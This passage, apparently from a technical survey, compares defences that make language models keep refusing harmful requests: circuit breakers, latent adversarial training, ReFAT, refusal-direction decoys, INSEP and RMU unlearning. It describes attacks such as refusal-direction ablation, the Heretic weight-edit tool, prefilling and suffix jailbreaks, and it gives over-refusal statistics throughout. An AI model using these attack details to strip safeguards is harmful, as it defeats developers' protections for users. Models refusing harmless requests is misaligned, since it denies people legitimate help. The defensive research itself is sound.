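Wertheizer and colleagues also found that circuit breakers can make a model garble its answers to harmless requests, a problem that refusal rates can miss. They retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on 1,320 harmless requests from the hard part of OR-Bench. On these requests, 77.1% of Llama-3's answers and 22.1% of Mistral's were garbled. Llama-3's refusal rate fell by 48.6 percentage points, which would seem like an improvement if one looked only at that rate. Its MT-Bench score dropped by only 0.18 and its MMLU score by 1.6 points, so neither test revealed the problem.

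Over-refusal rates from different studies of circuit breakers are comparable only if the studies treat garbled answers in the same way. For models with circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase or had high perplexity, which would include most garbled text. A count based only on refusal phrases would miss that text.

Retraining does not always cause garbling on this scale. *HARC* reports another retraining, of Llama-3.1-8B, in which the refusal rate on XSTest barely moved, from 10.9% to 11.3%. The judge had instructions to count answers without content as refusals, so widespread garbling would have raised this figure. The two retrainings used different model versions and were tested on different harmless requests, so it isn't clear which difference produced the gap in results. However, Brugere and colleagues also found many malformed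 answers on Mistral.

### Whether layers 10 and 20 work in another model

*HARC* also retrained Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, so layers 10 and 20 are 36% and 71% of the way through it, compared with 31% and 63% in a 32-layer model. A judge rated the harmfulness of answers to four kinds of jailbreak, and *HARC* reports the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as an attack success rate. Because this is an average harm score, 0.5 does not mean that half the attacks succeeded.

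Circuit breakers lowered the harm score on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.430 to 0.120. The same settings gave only weak protection on Qwen, so the researchers more than tripled α, raised the steps from 150 to 500, and quadrupled the batch size. Even then, Qwen's harm score fell only from 0.632 to 0.509, and it rose slightly for one of the four attacks, which hides the request inside nested fictional scenes. Targeting layers 9 and 24 also gave only partial protection.

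This is evidence against assuming that a published pair of layers will work in a new model. It is much weaker evidence that layers 10 and 20 are wrong for Qwen, because the researchers tried only two pairs and other pairs might do no better. Qwen's activations on harmful text may just be harder to separate from its other activations with this loss.

The training also differed from the original. The harmful set came from WildJailbreak, and *HARC* describes adapters only in the target layers, whereas Zou and colleagues put them in all of layers 0 to 20. Adapting fewer layers would limit how much training could reroute activations, but this cannot explain the whole gap between the two models, since the same arrangement worked on Llama. Finding out whether placement is the problem in Qwen would require testing many more target layers with everything else fixed, preferably with adapters in all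 the layers below the deeper target.

### Other losses at other depths

RepBend, a method by Yousefpour and colleagues, spreads its loss over many more layers. The version that *HARC* tested, a re-implementation from the original paper, minimises

½|v_s|² − 0.5|v_u|² − 0.1 cos(A_u) + 0.3 KL

The vector v_s is the change that training has made to activations on harmless text, averaged over all layers. The vector v_u is the corresponding change on harmful text, averaged from layer 20 to the last layer. The cosine term pulls activations towards refusal, and the KL term keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original model's.

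The second term in RepBend's loss has no lower limit. It contributes −2 if training moves harmful activations by a distance of 2, and −50 if training moves them by 10. RepBend therefore relies on its other terms, and on ending the training in time, to stop harmful activations from moving further and further. The rerouting loss in circuit breakers, by contrast, stops at zero once the activations are at right angles to the original ones.

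The method called HARC uses a few late layers and is much more selective about what it changes there. It trains the model to activate both of the directions that Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated, harmfulness and refusal, whenever a request is harmful. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the end of the user's instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

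max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If a jailbreak leaves p_harm at 0.6 but lowers p_ref to 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar loss pushes both cosines down to zero. The researchers call this coupling, but the formula only adds the two terms and doesn't make either signal depend on the other, so any link between them has to develop during training.

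HARC applies the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness signal often returned while the model was writing a harmful answer, even when a jailbreak had suppressed it in the prompt. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse explicitly and preserve its behaviour on harmless text.

To choose its target layers, HARC gives each layer the score

(1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the answer) × |cos(harm in prompt, harm in answer)| × |cos(refusal in prompt, refusal in answer)|

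A layer scores well if the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct in both the prompt and the answer, and each direction stays similar between the two. For example, suppose the cosine between harmfulness and refusal is 0.1 in the prompt and 0.3 in the answer, and the cosines between each direction in the prompt and the same direction in the answer are 0.6 and 0.5. The score is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.19. If harmfulness and refusal nearly coincide in the prompt, with a cosine of 0.8 instead of 0.1, the score drops to about 0.04.

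The method selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen. In both models, these were the last four layers the search allowed, because it excludes layers at either end of the network, so later layers might have scored higher. Scores varied with relative depth in much the same way in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which suggests that a developer could use the same relative depth in a larger model of the same family. But the score describes the geometry of the directions, and the researchers did not test whether layers with higher scores gave better protection.

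The table shows the results for all three methods in *HARC*. The refusal rates are for harmless XSTest requests.

| Method | Target layers | Llama harm score | Llama refusals | Qwen harm score | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 10 and 20 | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 20 to last, for harmful text | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
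| HARC | 25–28 (Llama), 21–24 (Qwen) | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

The table can't establish that late layers are the best target or that a wide band is the worst, because the methods also differ in their losses, data and length of training. HARC trained for 4,000 steps and had examples of refusals to imitate, whereas circuit breakers trained for at most 500 steps and had no such examples.

RepBend's near-total refusal may also be specific to this re-implementation. When Wertheizer and colleagues trained RepBend on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench requests rose by only 9 to 10 percentage points, although 10% of Mistral's answers were garbled.

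HARC's protection may be easier to remove than that of circuit breakers. After fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, the Llama model protected with HARC behaved like the original model, while circuit breakers kept part of their effect up to about 400 examples. The researchers attribute the difference to the small number of directions that HARC changes, though the methods' different layer depths or loss functions could also contribute.

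AnchorRep targets one layer halfway through the network. Wertheizer and colleagues designed it to defend against jailbreaks that an attacker optimises on one model and then uses on another. Such attacks transfer more often between related models with similar internal representations, so AnchorRep trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model.

The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how prompts relate to one another in each model. If two prompts lie close together and a third lies far away in both models, the similarity is high even if the models represent the prompts along different directions. AnchorRep lowers this similarity for harmful prompts, while other terms in its training loss pull the activations towards refusal and protect harmless answers. It reduced the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral-7B from 36% to about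 1% without producing garbled answers.

### Comparisons that change only the site

Wertheizer and colleagues varied AnchorRep's target layer in five models. In a 32-layer model, the three depths they describe correspond to layers 8, 16 and 20.

| Depth of target layer | Result |
|---|---|
| 25% | 12.2% of Mistral's harmless answers garbled; refusal rates shifted by between −34 and +52 points across the five models |
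| 50% | Almost no successful attacks and no garbled answers in any of the models |
| 62.5% | Harmless answers intact, but up to 20% of attacks succeeded on Llama-3 |

In a separate test of Llama-3 without the defence, at most 1% of attacks from any other model succeeded. If the attacks in the depth comparison were similar, the 20% figure means that training at layer 20 made Llama-3 less safe.

Layer 20 is also the deeper of the two circuit-breaker targets, and it worked well there together with layer 10. Evidently, a layer can suit one loss and not another. AnchorRep's results are a reason to sweep the layers for any new method, but they don't show that the middle layer is best for rerouting.

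Even this comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the target layer, because AnchorRep is very sensitive to the weight on its similarity loss. At the chosen depth in Mistral, doubling the weight raised refusals of harmless requests by 49 percentage points over the undefended model, and cutting it to about a quarter raised them by 76 points. A weight tuned for layer 16 could work poorly at layers 8 and 20. If so, retuning it at each depth might widen the range of usable layers. The comparison also varies how much of the model is trained, since a deeper target lets the loss train adapters in more layers.

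Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the structure behind compliance is localised in the middle of the network. But the layer where an intervention works best isn't necessarily where that structure is stored, as is also true of edits to facts. Targeting several layers at once worked no better than targeting one. Wertheizer and colleagues think this may be because spreading the training signal over more layers weakens it.

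*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes the other comparison of this kind, using models trained to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look dangerous. The "target layers" it varies are the layers being trained. One part of the loss measures the text the model produces, and another separates harmful from harmless activations at the last layer, wherever the adapters are.

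They chose the trained layers by looking for the place where harmful and benign prompts become distinct. At each layer they computed

g = (similarity among benign prompts + similarity among harmful prompts)/2 − similarity between the two groups

and selected the block of layers over which g grew fastest on average. Because the increases within a block add up to the difference between its last and first layers, the choice depends only on g at the two ends. In Llama-2-7B, it gave layers 12 to 22.

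The table shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered on three of the five tests.

| Trained layers | XSTest | OR-Bench Hard | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| 13 | 78.7% | 53.4% | 71.2% |
| 1–11 | 82.7% | 61.9% | 80.0% |
| 12–22 | 95.1% | 77.0% | 90.2% |
| 14–24 | 84.0% | 62.4% | 80.5% |
| 23–32 | 80.9% | 56.0% | 74.9% |
| 1–32 | 95.6% | 77.0% | 88.9% |

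In plots of the activations, harmful and harmless requests looked easiest to separate at layer 13, but training that layer alone did little except on OR-Bench. That run trained one layer instead of the main run's eleven, so it may have had too few adjustable weights to do more. Comparing layers 1–11, 12–22 and 14–24 is a better test of layer position, because each block has eleven layers and Chen and colleagues kept the other training settings fixed.

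Layers 12–22 did best by a wide margin. The gap to layers 14–24 is surprisingly large, since the two blocks share nine layers. Replacing layers 12 and 13 with layers 23 and 24 lowered the share of answered requests by 10 to 15 percentage points on three tests, but by less than 3 points on a fourth. Chen and colleagues trained with a fixed random seed, so repeating the comparison with other seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

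Training all 32 layers worked about as well as training only layers 12–22, which needed about a third of the adapter weights. The choice of layers also made little difference to safety. The model gave safe responses to 96% or 97% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench whether early, middle, late or all layers were trained. These results are about fixing over-refusal in an old model, and they don't show which layers would best protect a model against jailbreaks.

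Wertheizer and colleagues put adapters throughout the network, varied where they measured the loss, and found no benefit from measuring it at several layers. Chen and colleagues instead varied which weights could change, and found a large benefit from training several layers. The two results are compatible, since a method could work best with one target layer and many trained layers. For circuit breakers, a developer would have to vary the two choices separately, because moving the deeper target from layer 20 to layer 16 in the original design would also remove the adapters from layers 17 to 20.

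## Training refusal to survive damage inside the network

A developer can strengthen refusal by damaging the model's activations during training and updating the weights so that the model still refuses. This targets the refusal that should come before a harmful answer, whereas circuit breakers disrupt the answer itself. Latent adversarial training searches for the most harmful damage it can find, while other methods remove the refusal direction. Some newer defences instead make that direction hard for an attacker to estimate.

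### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat training as a game between an adversary and the model. Each harmful request x comes with a refusal y and a harmful answer z. Let f be the layers below the perturbed site and g the layers above it. The inner step looks for a change δ to the activations that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

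minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), z) over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε

The outer step then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite that change:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over the weights of f and g

Here L is a loss that is high when the model gives the text a low probability, and the bound ε stops the adversary from overwriting the activation. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 3. A harmful request produces a signal of 5, and the adversary can shift the signal by up to 3, so the adversary can lower it to 2 and get an answer. If training raises the signal to 7, the same shift leaves it at 4 and the model still refuses. But if training also raises the signal for a harmless request that looks dangerous, from 2 to 4, the model will refuse that request too.

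In earlier, untargeted versions of the method, the adversary only made the good answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version did about as well against some attacks and much better against others.

On Llama-3-8B, prefilling attacks succeeded 49% of the time against the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% after the full method, which adds perturbations to that training. Ordinary refusal training accounted for most of that drop, but it raised the success rate of attacks rewritten by another language model from 9% to 14%, while the full method lowered it to 3%. The full method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, and the model's MMLU score fell by 2.5 points.

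Later tests found much more over-refusal than the original tests did. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3 on harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful ones, and the trained model answered 99.8% of them. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that a publicly released Llama-3 model trained this way answered only 21% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 95% for the original model. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that targeted training raised over-refusal on 130 OR-Bench requests from 10% to 45%.

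Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, retrained four models with latent adversarial training and, separately, with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers did worse overall, mainly because fluency fell close to zero on three of the models. But fluency was scored on answers to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are supposed to make the text incoherent, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method does less damage in ordinary use.

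### Which layers to perturb

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32-layer models. They report that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. The reference code Brugere and colleagues used to compare defences also perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

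Spreading the perturbations across several layers could plausibly make refusal more robust. If the damage is at layer 8, the 24 layers after it can learn to restore the refusal. Almost no layers remain to do this after damage at layer 30, so the earlier layers have to learn to produce a signal strong enough to survive it. Training at only one of these depths might leave the model weak at the other. But each perturbed layer has its own bound ε, so an adversary at four layers can do more total damage than an adversary at one. A fair test of whether spreading helps would hold the total perturbation strength constant.

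Fixed layer numbers also don't carry over to models of a different depth. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so it lacks most of the default sites. This may partly explain the extreme over-refusal that Brugere and colleagues found in that model.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, chose the weakest layers by adding random noise at one layer for every generated token and checking whether the model then answered harmful requests. Noise at the weakest layer made Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answer 45% of the requests, and the model answered 89% of them with noise at at least one layer. Gu and colleagues call these shifts minor, but they scaled the noise to match the activation's mean and standard deviation, which makes it as long as the activation itself.

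Their defence, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds the same kind of noise at the layers where the noise had succeeded and trains the model to give its original safe answer. After 20 training steps, they blended the trained weights with the original ones, using as much of the trained model as they could without losing more than five points on a common-sense test. The table shows the results for the three chat models.

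| Model | Weakest layer before | Attack success there | Weakest layer after | Attack success there | Share of trained weights in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 60% | 7 | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 | 36% | 19 | 13% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 35% | 14 | 30% | 10% |

In every model, a different layer was the weakest after training, but it was less vulnerable than the original weakest layer had been. Training at the weak layers therefore reduced the weakness as well as moving it. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B may have been small because little of the trained model went into the blend. Gu and colleagues did not compare their method with training at the same number of randomly chosen layers, so the benefit of finding the weak layers first is unknown.

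### Training with the refusal direction removed

ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) uses directional ablation of the refusal direction as the damage. This imitates jailbreaks that suppress that direction and avoids searching for a perturbation at every step. In Brugere and colleagues' re-implementation, training removes the direction from the last 75% of the layers with probability one half, and re-estimates it every four steps as the weights change.

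The range of ablated layers affects what the model can learn. Suppose a model refuses when the first coordinate of its residual stream is above 3, and a harmful prompt gives (5, 4), where the second coordinate also holds information about harm. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 4). If the ablation stops a few layers before the end, the remaining layers can learn to copy the second coordinate into the first, which gives (4, 4), and the model refuses again. If the ablation continues to the last layer, no layer can restore the first coordinate, so the model has to learn to refuse from the second. Only this solution would survive the weight-edit attack, which stops every layer from writing to the first coordinate.

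DeepRefusal (Xie et al., 2025) also ablates the refusal direction during training, but at random. Later layers therefore sometimes receive a residual stream without that direction and have a chance to rebuild it. Xie et al. tested the method on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using attacks that included ablation, prefilling and optimised suffixes.

The effect of damage also depends on where in a layer it occurs. Yi and colleagues subtracted a refusal vector at different points in each layer of an undefended model. The model gave harmful answers to 39% of HarmBench requests when they subtracted the vector from the residual stream after each layer, and to 34% when they subtracted it before each layer. When they subtracted it only from the output of the attention or MLP block, the rate was 7% or 8%. A developer who trains against damage at a single block's output may therefore be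 training against an attack that rarely works.

Yi and colleagues' defence trains the model to refuse while the refusal vector is subtracted from its activations, but only in the dimensions where harmful and harmless prompts differ most consistently. At run time, it also moves the activations of harmless prompts that look dangerous towards those of ordinary prompts. On Llama-3-8B, an attack that searches for effective prompt text succeeded 14% of the time against both parts together and 68% against the training alone. Much of the protection therefore came from the run-time step, which anyone with the weights can leave out. The full defence was much weaker on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, where the same attack succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 76% against the original model.

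Muhamed and colleagues compared trained defences on Llama-3-8B under three attacks. The first removes each layer's refusal direction once. The second re-estimates the direction after each removal, up to eight times. The third is Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for an effective weight edit. The table gives attack success rates and the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered.

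| Defence | Direction removed once | Worst result with re-estimation | Heretic | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | – | 89% | 95% |
| Latent adversarial training | 7% | – | 82% | 21% |
| ReFAT | 4% | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers | 1% | 75% | 24% | 96% |
| RepBend | 5% | 58% | 1% | 98% |

Resistance to a single removal did not reliably predict the other results. ReFAT blocked nearly all attacks of the kind used in its training, but Heretic succeeded almost as often against it as against the undefended model. The ReFAT model also lost much of its fluency under attack. Its MT-Bench score fell to 2.5 out of 10 after one removal, so some of its apparent resistance came from producing poor text.

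ReFAT's performance also varies between models. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests of a single removal, attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Yi-1.5-9B, 8% on Qwen3-8B and 58% on Mistral-7B. Brugere and colleagues' version hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B. It lowered the harm score under ablation only from 0.80 to 0.73, and it raised the score under prefilling from 0.10 to 0.53. Adding refusals of prefilled answers to ReFAT's training lowered the prefilling score to 0.20.

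Extended refusal, which Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed in 2025, spreads the refusal signal over more token positions. Attackers usually estimate the refusal direction from activations at the last prompt token or a few nearby, so this should make the direction harder to estimate there. Brugere and colleagues note that the defence was tested only against the standard attack, on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and was not compared with other defences. An attacker who chose different positions might do better.

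### Disguising the direction

An attacker who wants to remove refusal must first estimate its direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, makes this harder with AMRA, a method that edits the weights directly. ("Abliteration" is a common name for the weight-edit attack.) AMRA makes blocks write the refusal signal to the stream along a random direction, called the alias, instead of the original one. It then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that later blocks respond to the alias as they did to the original signal.

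The edit to a writing matrix W is

W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

where the rows of R are the directions to hide and the rows of A are their aliases. Suppose R is (1, 0, 0), A is (0, 0, 1), and a block would normally write (3, 4, 0). The edited block writes

(3, 4, 0) + 3 × [(0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0)] = (0, 4, 3)

and the matrices that read the stream learn to treat the 3 in the last coordinate as a refusal signal. Someone measuring this one output could still find the alias, since it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones just as well. The disguise therefore relies on using many different aliases, and an attacker who removes one should leave the others in place.

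A search over settings selected layers 9 to 31 in Llama-3-8B and 9 to 41 in Gemma-2-9B, nearly all the layers above the first quarter of each network. On Llama, AMRA raised the refusal score after the attack from 5.7 to 7.8. If these scores are log-odds of a refusal, as in Arditi and colleagues' work, even the undefended model usually still refused after the attack, so the test was weak. On Gemma, AMRA raised the score from −16.0 to −1.3, a large change but still on the side of compliance. GSM8K accuracy also fell from 56% to 34%. Truong stresses that the developer has to apply the edit before the first release, because anyone with the original weights can attack those.

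Muhamed and colleagues' method, Decoy Direction Optimization or DDO, leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a larger one beside it. It takes over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the stream. When a prompt activates the refusal direction, these neurons write a large vector u at right angles to it. If a is the input's component along the refusal direction, each neuron writes

s × βa² × σ(βa) × u

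where s and β set the strength, and σ is a function that is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. The decoy therefore grows with the square of the refusal signal and stays small when the signal is negative. An attacker who compares harmful with harmless prompts gets a direction made up mostly of decoy.

The decoy's layer matters because removing a direction also removes everything that lies along it. Suppose the first coordinate is the refusal signal, the second is the decoy, and harmless prompts stay at (0, 0). At an early layer, the decoy neurons turn a weak signal of 1 into (1, 30). A later layer adds 4 units of refusal, which gives (5, 30). The attacker estimates a separate direction for each layer and removes it there. The first removal takes the stream from (1, 30) to (0, 0), but the later layer still adds its 4 units, giving (4, 0). Removing the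 second direction, (5, 30), changes this only to about (3.9, −0.6), so most of the refusal survives. If the decoy and the refusal had entered at the same layer, the attacker would have removed both together.

Muhamed and colleagues recommend placing decoys before the layers that produce refusal. They found that decoys within those layers can disrupt ordinary refusals and make the model more vulnerable, mainly in models where ablating any one of a few layers nearly eliminates refusal. Placement mattered less in models that produce refusal redundantly across many layers. Developers can therefore use the earlier searches for causally important layers to identify where not to place decoys.

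On Llama-3-8B, DDO cut the success rate of a single removal from 85% to 1.8%, and Heretic's from 89% to 18%. The model still answered 92% of harmless XSTest requests. Random decoys cut the success rate of a single removal only to 72%, so most of the protection came from optimising the decoys against a simulated attack. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

DDO did no better than the trained defences when the attacker kept re-estimating the direction. For a version with more varied decoys, the worst-case attack success rate was 65%. Using more decoys with the same total strength also makes each one weaker. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of decoy groups from one to four, the success rate of attacks that remove 16 directions fell from 5% to 2%, but the success rate of attacks that remove only one rose from 10% to 27%.

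### Making harmful and harmless activations harder to separate

INSEP tries to leave the attacker with little to estimate. For each layer, it measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along the refusal direction:

d = (difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. Moving the means to 3.2 and 2.8 reduces d to 0.16/2 = 0.08. Shrinking all the activations would not reduce d, because the squared difference and the variances would shrink by the same factor.

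The loss averages d over the w layers where d is largest. If four layers have d values of 8, 6, 3 and 1, the loss is 8 when w = 1, 7 when w = 2, and 4.5 when w = 4. By default, w = 1 and every layer is a candidate, so each training step works on the layer that is currently easiest to exploit, and training moves to another layer once that one has improved. At each step, an adversary also takes 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart.

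Brugere and colleagues varied the number of layers while searching over INSEP's settings on Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each run from 0 to 1, combining harm under two attacks with answer quality and knowledge.

| Layers in the loss | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.945 |
| All | 26 | 0.942 |

The number of layers made almost no difference. Other settings varied between the runs, and only a few used two or three layers, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Even with w = 1, the training can reach every layer over time, so the result does not show that protecting one fixed layer would be enough.

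Another experiment edited only the layers whose separation was greater than it was after randomly relabelling the prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, this meant editing far fewer layers, and it protected the model about as well as editing every layer, as long as the threshold was not too strict. On Mistral-7B, it did worse than editing every layer. Skipping layers that already look safe can therefore work in some models, but it is not a reliable default.

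Reducing the separation alone could also destroy refusal, so three more loss terms train the model to keep its original refusals, keep its original answers to harmless requests, and refuse after a prefilled opening. On the composite score described below, these three terms alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.471 with no defence to 0.705, and adding the separation term raised it to 0.878. Leaving out the separation term also increased the harm score under ordinary ablation from 0.05 to 0.38.

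After INSEP, harmful and harmless prompts can still be told apart inside the model, but not along the refusal direction. At layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC along that direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is no better than guessing, while a classifier free to use any direction still reached 0.999. Removing the direction that this classifier found gave a harm score of only 0.04, compared with 0.40 in the undefended model. The model can therefore still use the difference between the prompts to refuse, and removing the direction that best separates them does not stop it from refusing.

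### INSEP's benchmark

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences under five attacks, on eight models from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth is prefilling. The attacker can choose the layer for each weight edit by testing which one best removes refusal without degrading the model, so a defence that protected only the developer's preferred layer would do badly.

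The composite score is

(1 − average harm) × lowest quality measure × share of MMLU score retained

The quality measures are the share of answers that are well-formed, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. The last factor cannot exceed 1. For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, the five harm scores were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, which average 0.075. The lowest quality measure was 0.936 and the MMLU score did not fall, so the composite is

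0.925 × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.866

The published figure of 0.864 is the average of the scores that Brugere and colleagues calculated separately for each of three training runs. The table lists the results for all the defences on this model. ART is another method that trains refusal to persist after ablation, and Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Average harm | Lowest quality measure | MMLU retained | Composite |
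|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.936 | 100% | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.942 | 99% | 0.607 |
| Booster | 0.382 | 0.949 | 94% | 0.551 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.355 | 0.833 | 99% | 0.517 |
| None | 0.504 | 0.949 | 100% | 0.471 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.517 | 0.950 | 100% | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.527 | 85% | 0.416 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.961 | 100% | 0.291 |

AMRA had the lowest average harm but scored below the undefended model, because only about half of its answers addressed the question. On Gemma-2-2B, its harm score under ablation was 0.007, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question. Whenever another defence had less harm than INSEP on a model, it did so by damaging the model in a similar way.

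Rerouting's low default score, by contrast, reflects badly chosen settings as much as the method. Under all five attacks, the rerouted model was about as harmful as the undefended one, so the default training, with target layers 10 and 20, seems to have changed very little. *HARC* reports similar trouble with these layers in Qwen-2.5-7B. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations, including other sets of target layers, rerouting's best composite score rose to 0.763.

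Even the tuned version gave little or no protection against ordinary ablation. Its harm score was 0.82 under that attack, about the same as with no defence, compared with 0.03 or less under four other attacks. An attacker would choose ablation, and replacing the average harm with this worst case lowers the composite from 0.763 to about 0.16. The search had measured harm only under prefilling and one other weight edit, so it did not penalise this weakness.

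INSEP's advantage was larger when Brugere and colleagues counted only the most damaging attack on each defence. INSEP's average composite score across the eight models fell from 0.80 to 0.74, while the undefended models' score fell from 0.47 to 0.17. ART, which had the second-best worst-case score, fell from 0.56 to 0.40. Mistral-7B was the hardest model to protect, and its measured harm with INSEP was between 0.23 and 0.37 under every attack.

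Some features of the benchmark favour INSEP. Its developers designed the comparison and had to re-implement three of the other defences from their papers. They also included prefilling, an attack that INSEP trains against directly, though INSEP still had the best average with prefilling excluded. The attacks estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. An attack using unrelated prompts did no better on Llama-3.2-1B, with a harm score of 0.03, but the developers did not run this test on the other models. DDO came out too late to be included, so its results and INSEP's come from different attacks and models.

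The standard version of INSEP protects only the last token position, and this limit mattered more than the number of layers in the loss. When attackers could choose among the last five positions as well as the layers, worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.33. Training on all five positions lowered it to 0.13 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

In a small test, INSEP and the other six defences gave almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the defended model. This omission is important because repeated re-estimation raised attack success to at least 58% against every defence for which Muhamed and colleagues reported a worst case.

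## Unlearning: which layer to disrupt

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because an attacker who gets past the model's refusal can still use that knowledge. The developer provides a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set like the one used for circuit breakers. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disrupts the activations at a single layer and can fail completely if that layer is too deep.

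### Misdirecting the activations at one layer

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and a test for it, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous information but leave that information out, so that they could be made public. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The biology forget set consists of research papers related to the questions, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

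RMU trains the model to minimise

L = |h(x_f) − cu|² + α|h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)|²

where x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The activation h comes from the target layer of the model in training, and h₀ comes from the same layer of a frozen copy. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which stays fixed during training. The first term therefore pushes the activations on all forget text towards one meaningless vector of length c. The second term holds the activations on retain text still, and α sets how much that matters.

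In the usual setting, the target is layer 7 of a 32-layer model, counting from 0, and c is 6.5. Training changes only layers 5, 6 and 7. Li and colleagues had found this was enough for a closely related method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), and it saved enough memory to let them unlearn in a 34-billion-parameter model. CUT replaces the random target with h₀(x_f) + cv, where v is the difference between the model's activations when a prompt calls it a novice in a dangerous subject and when one calls it an expert.

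Layers 8 to 31 keep their original weights, so any facts stored there are still in the model after RMU. The model fails to use them because layer 7 now outputs much the same vector for every forget-set question. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for this account. On WMDP questions, the RMU model's most likely next tokens had lower scores than the original model's, as expected if it were close to guessing.

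Dang and colleagues also use this account to explain why RMU resists optimised suffixes. Attackers find such suffixes by following the gradient, which measures how a small change to the prompt would change the answer. If the activation at layer 7 stays near cu for every prompt, the gradient is close to zero and can't guide the search. In a test by Li and colleagues on just two prompts, a suffix attack extracted answers from the original 34-billion-parameter model within 50 steps but got only gibberish from the CUT version after 2,500. A near-zero gradient doesn't stop an attacker who can retrain layers 5 to 7.

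CUT's side effects fell mainly on subjects close to the forget set. On Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% and college biology hardly changed, but virology fell from 52% to 23%, which is no better than guessing. The retain set was Wikitext, whose general Wikipedia articles give little information about which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but CUT worked better with Wikitext, perhaps because text close to the forget set retaught the model some of what it was meant to forget.

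### Why later layers seemed unsuitable

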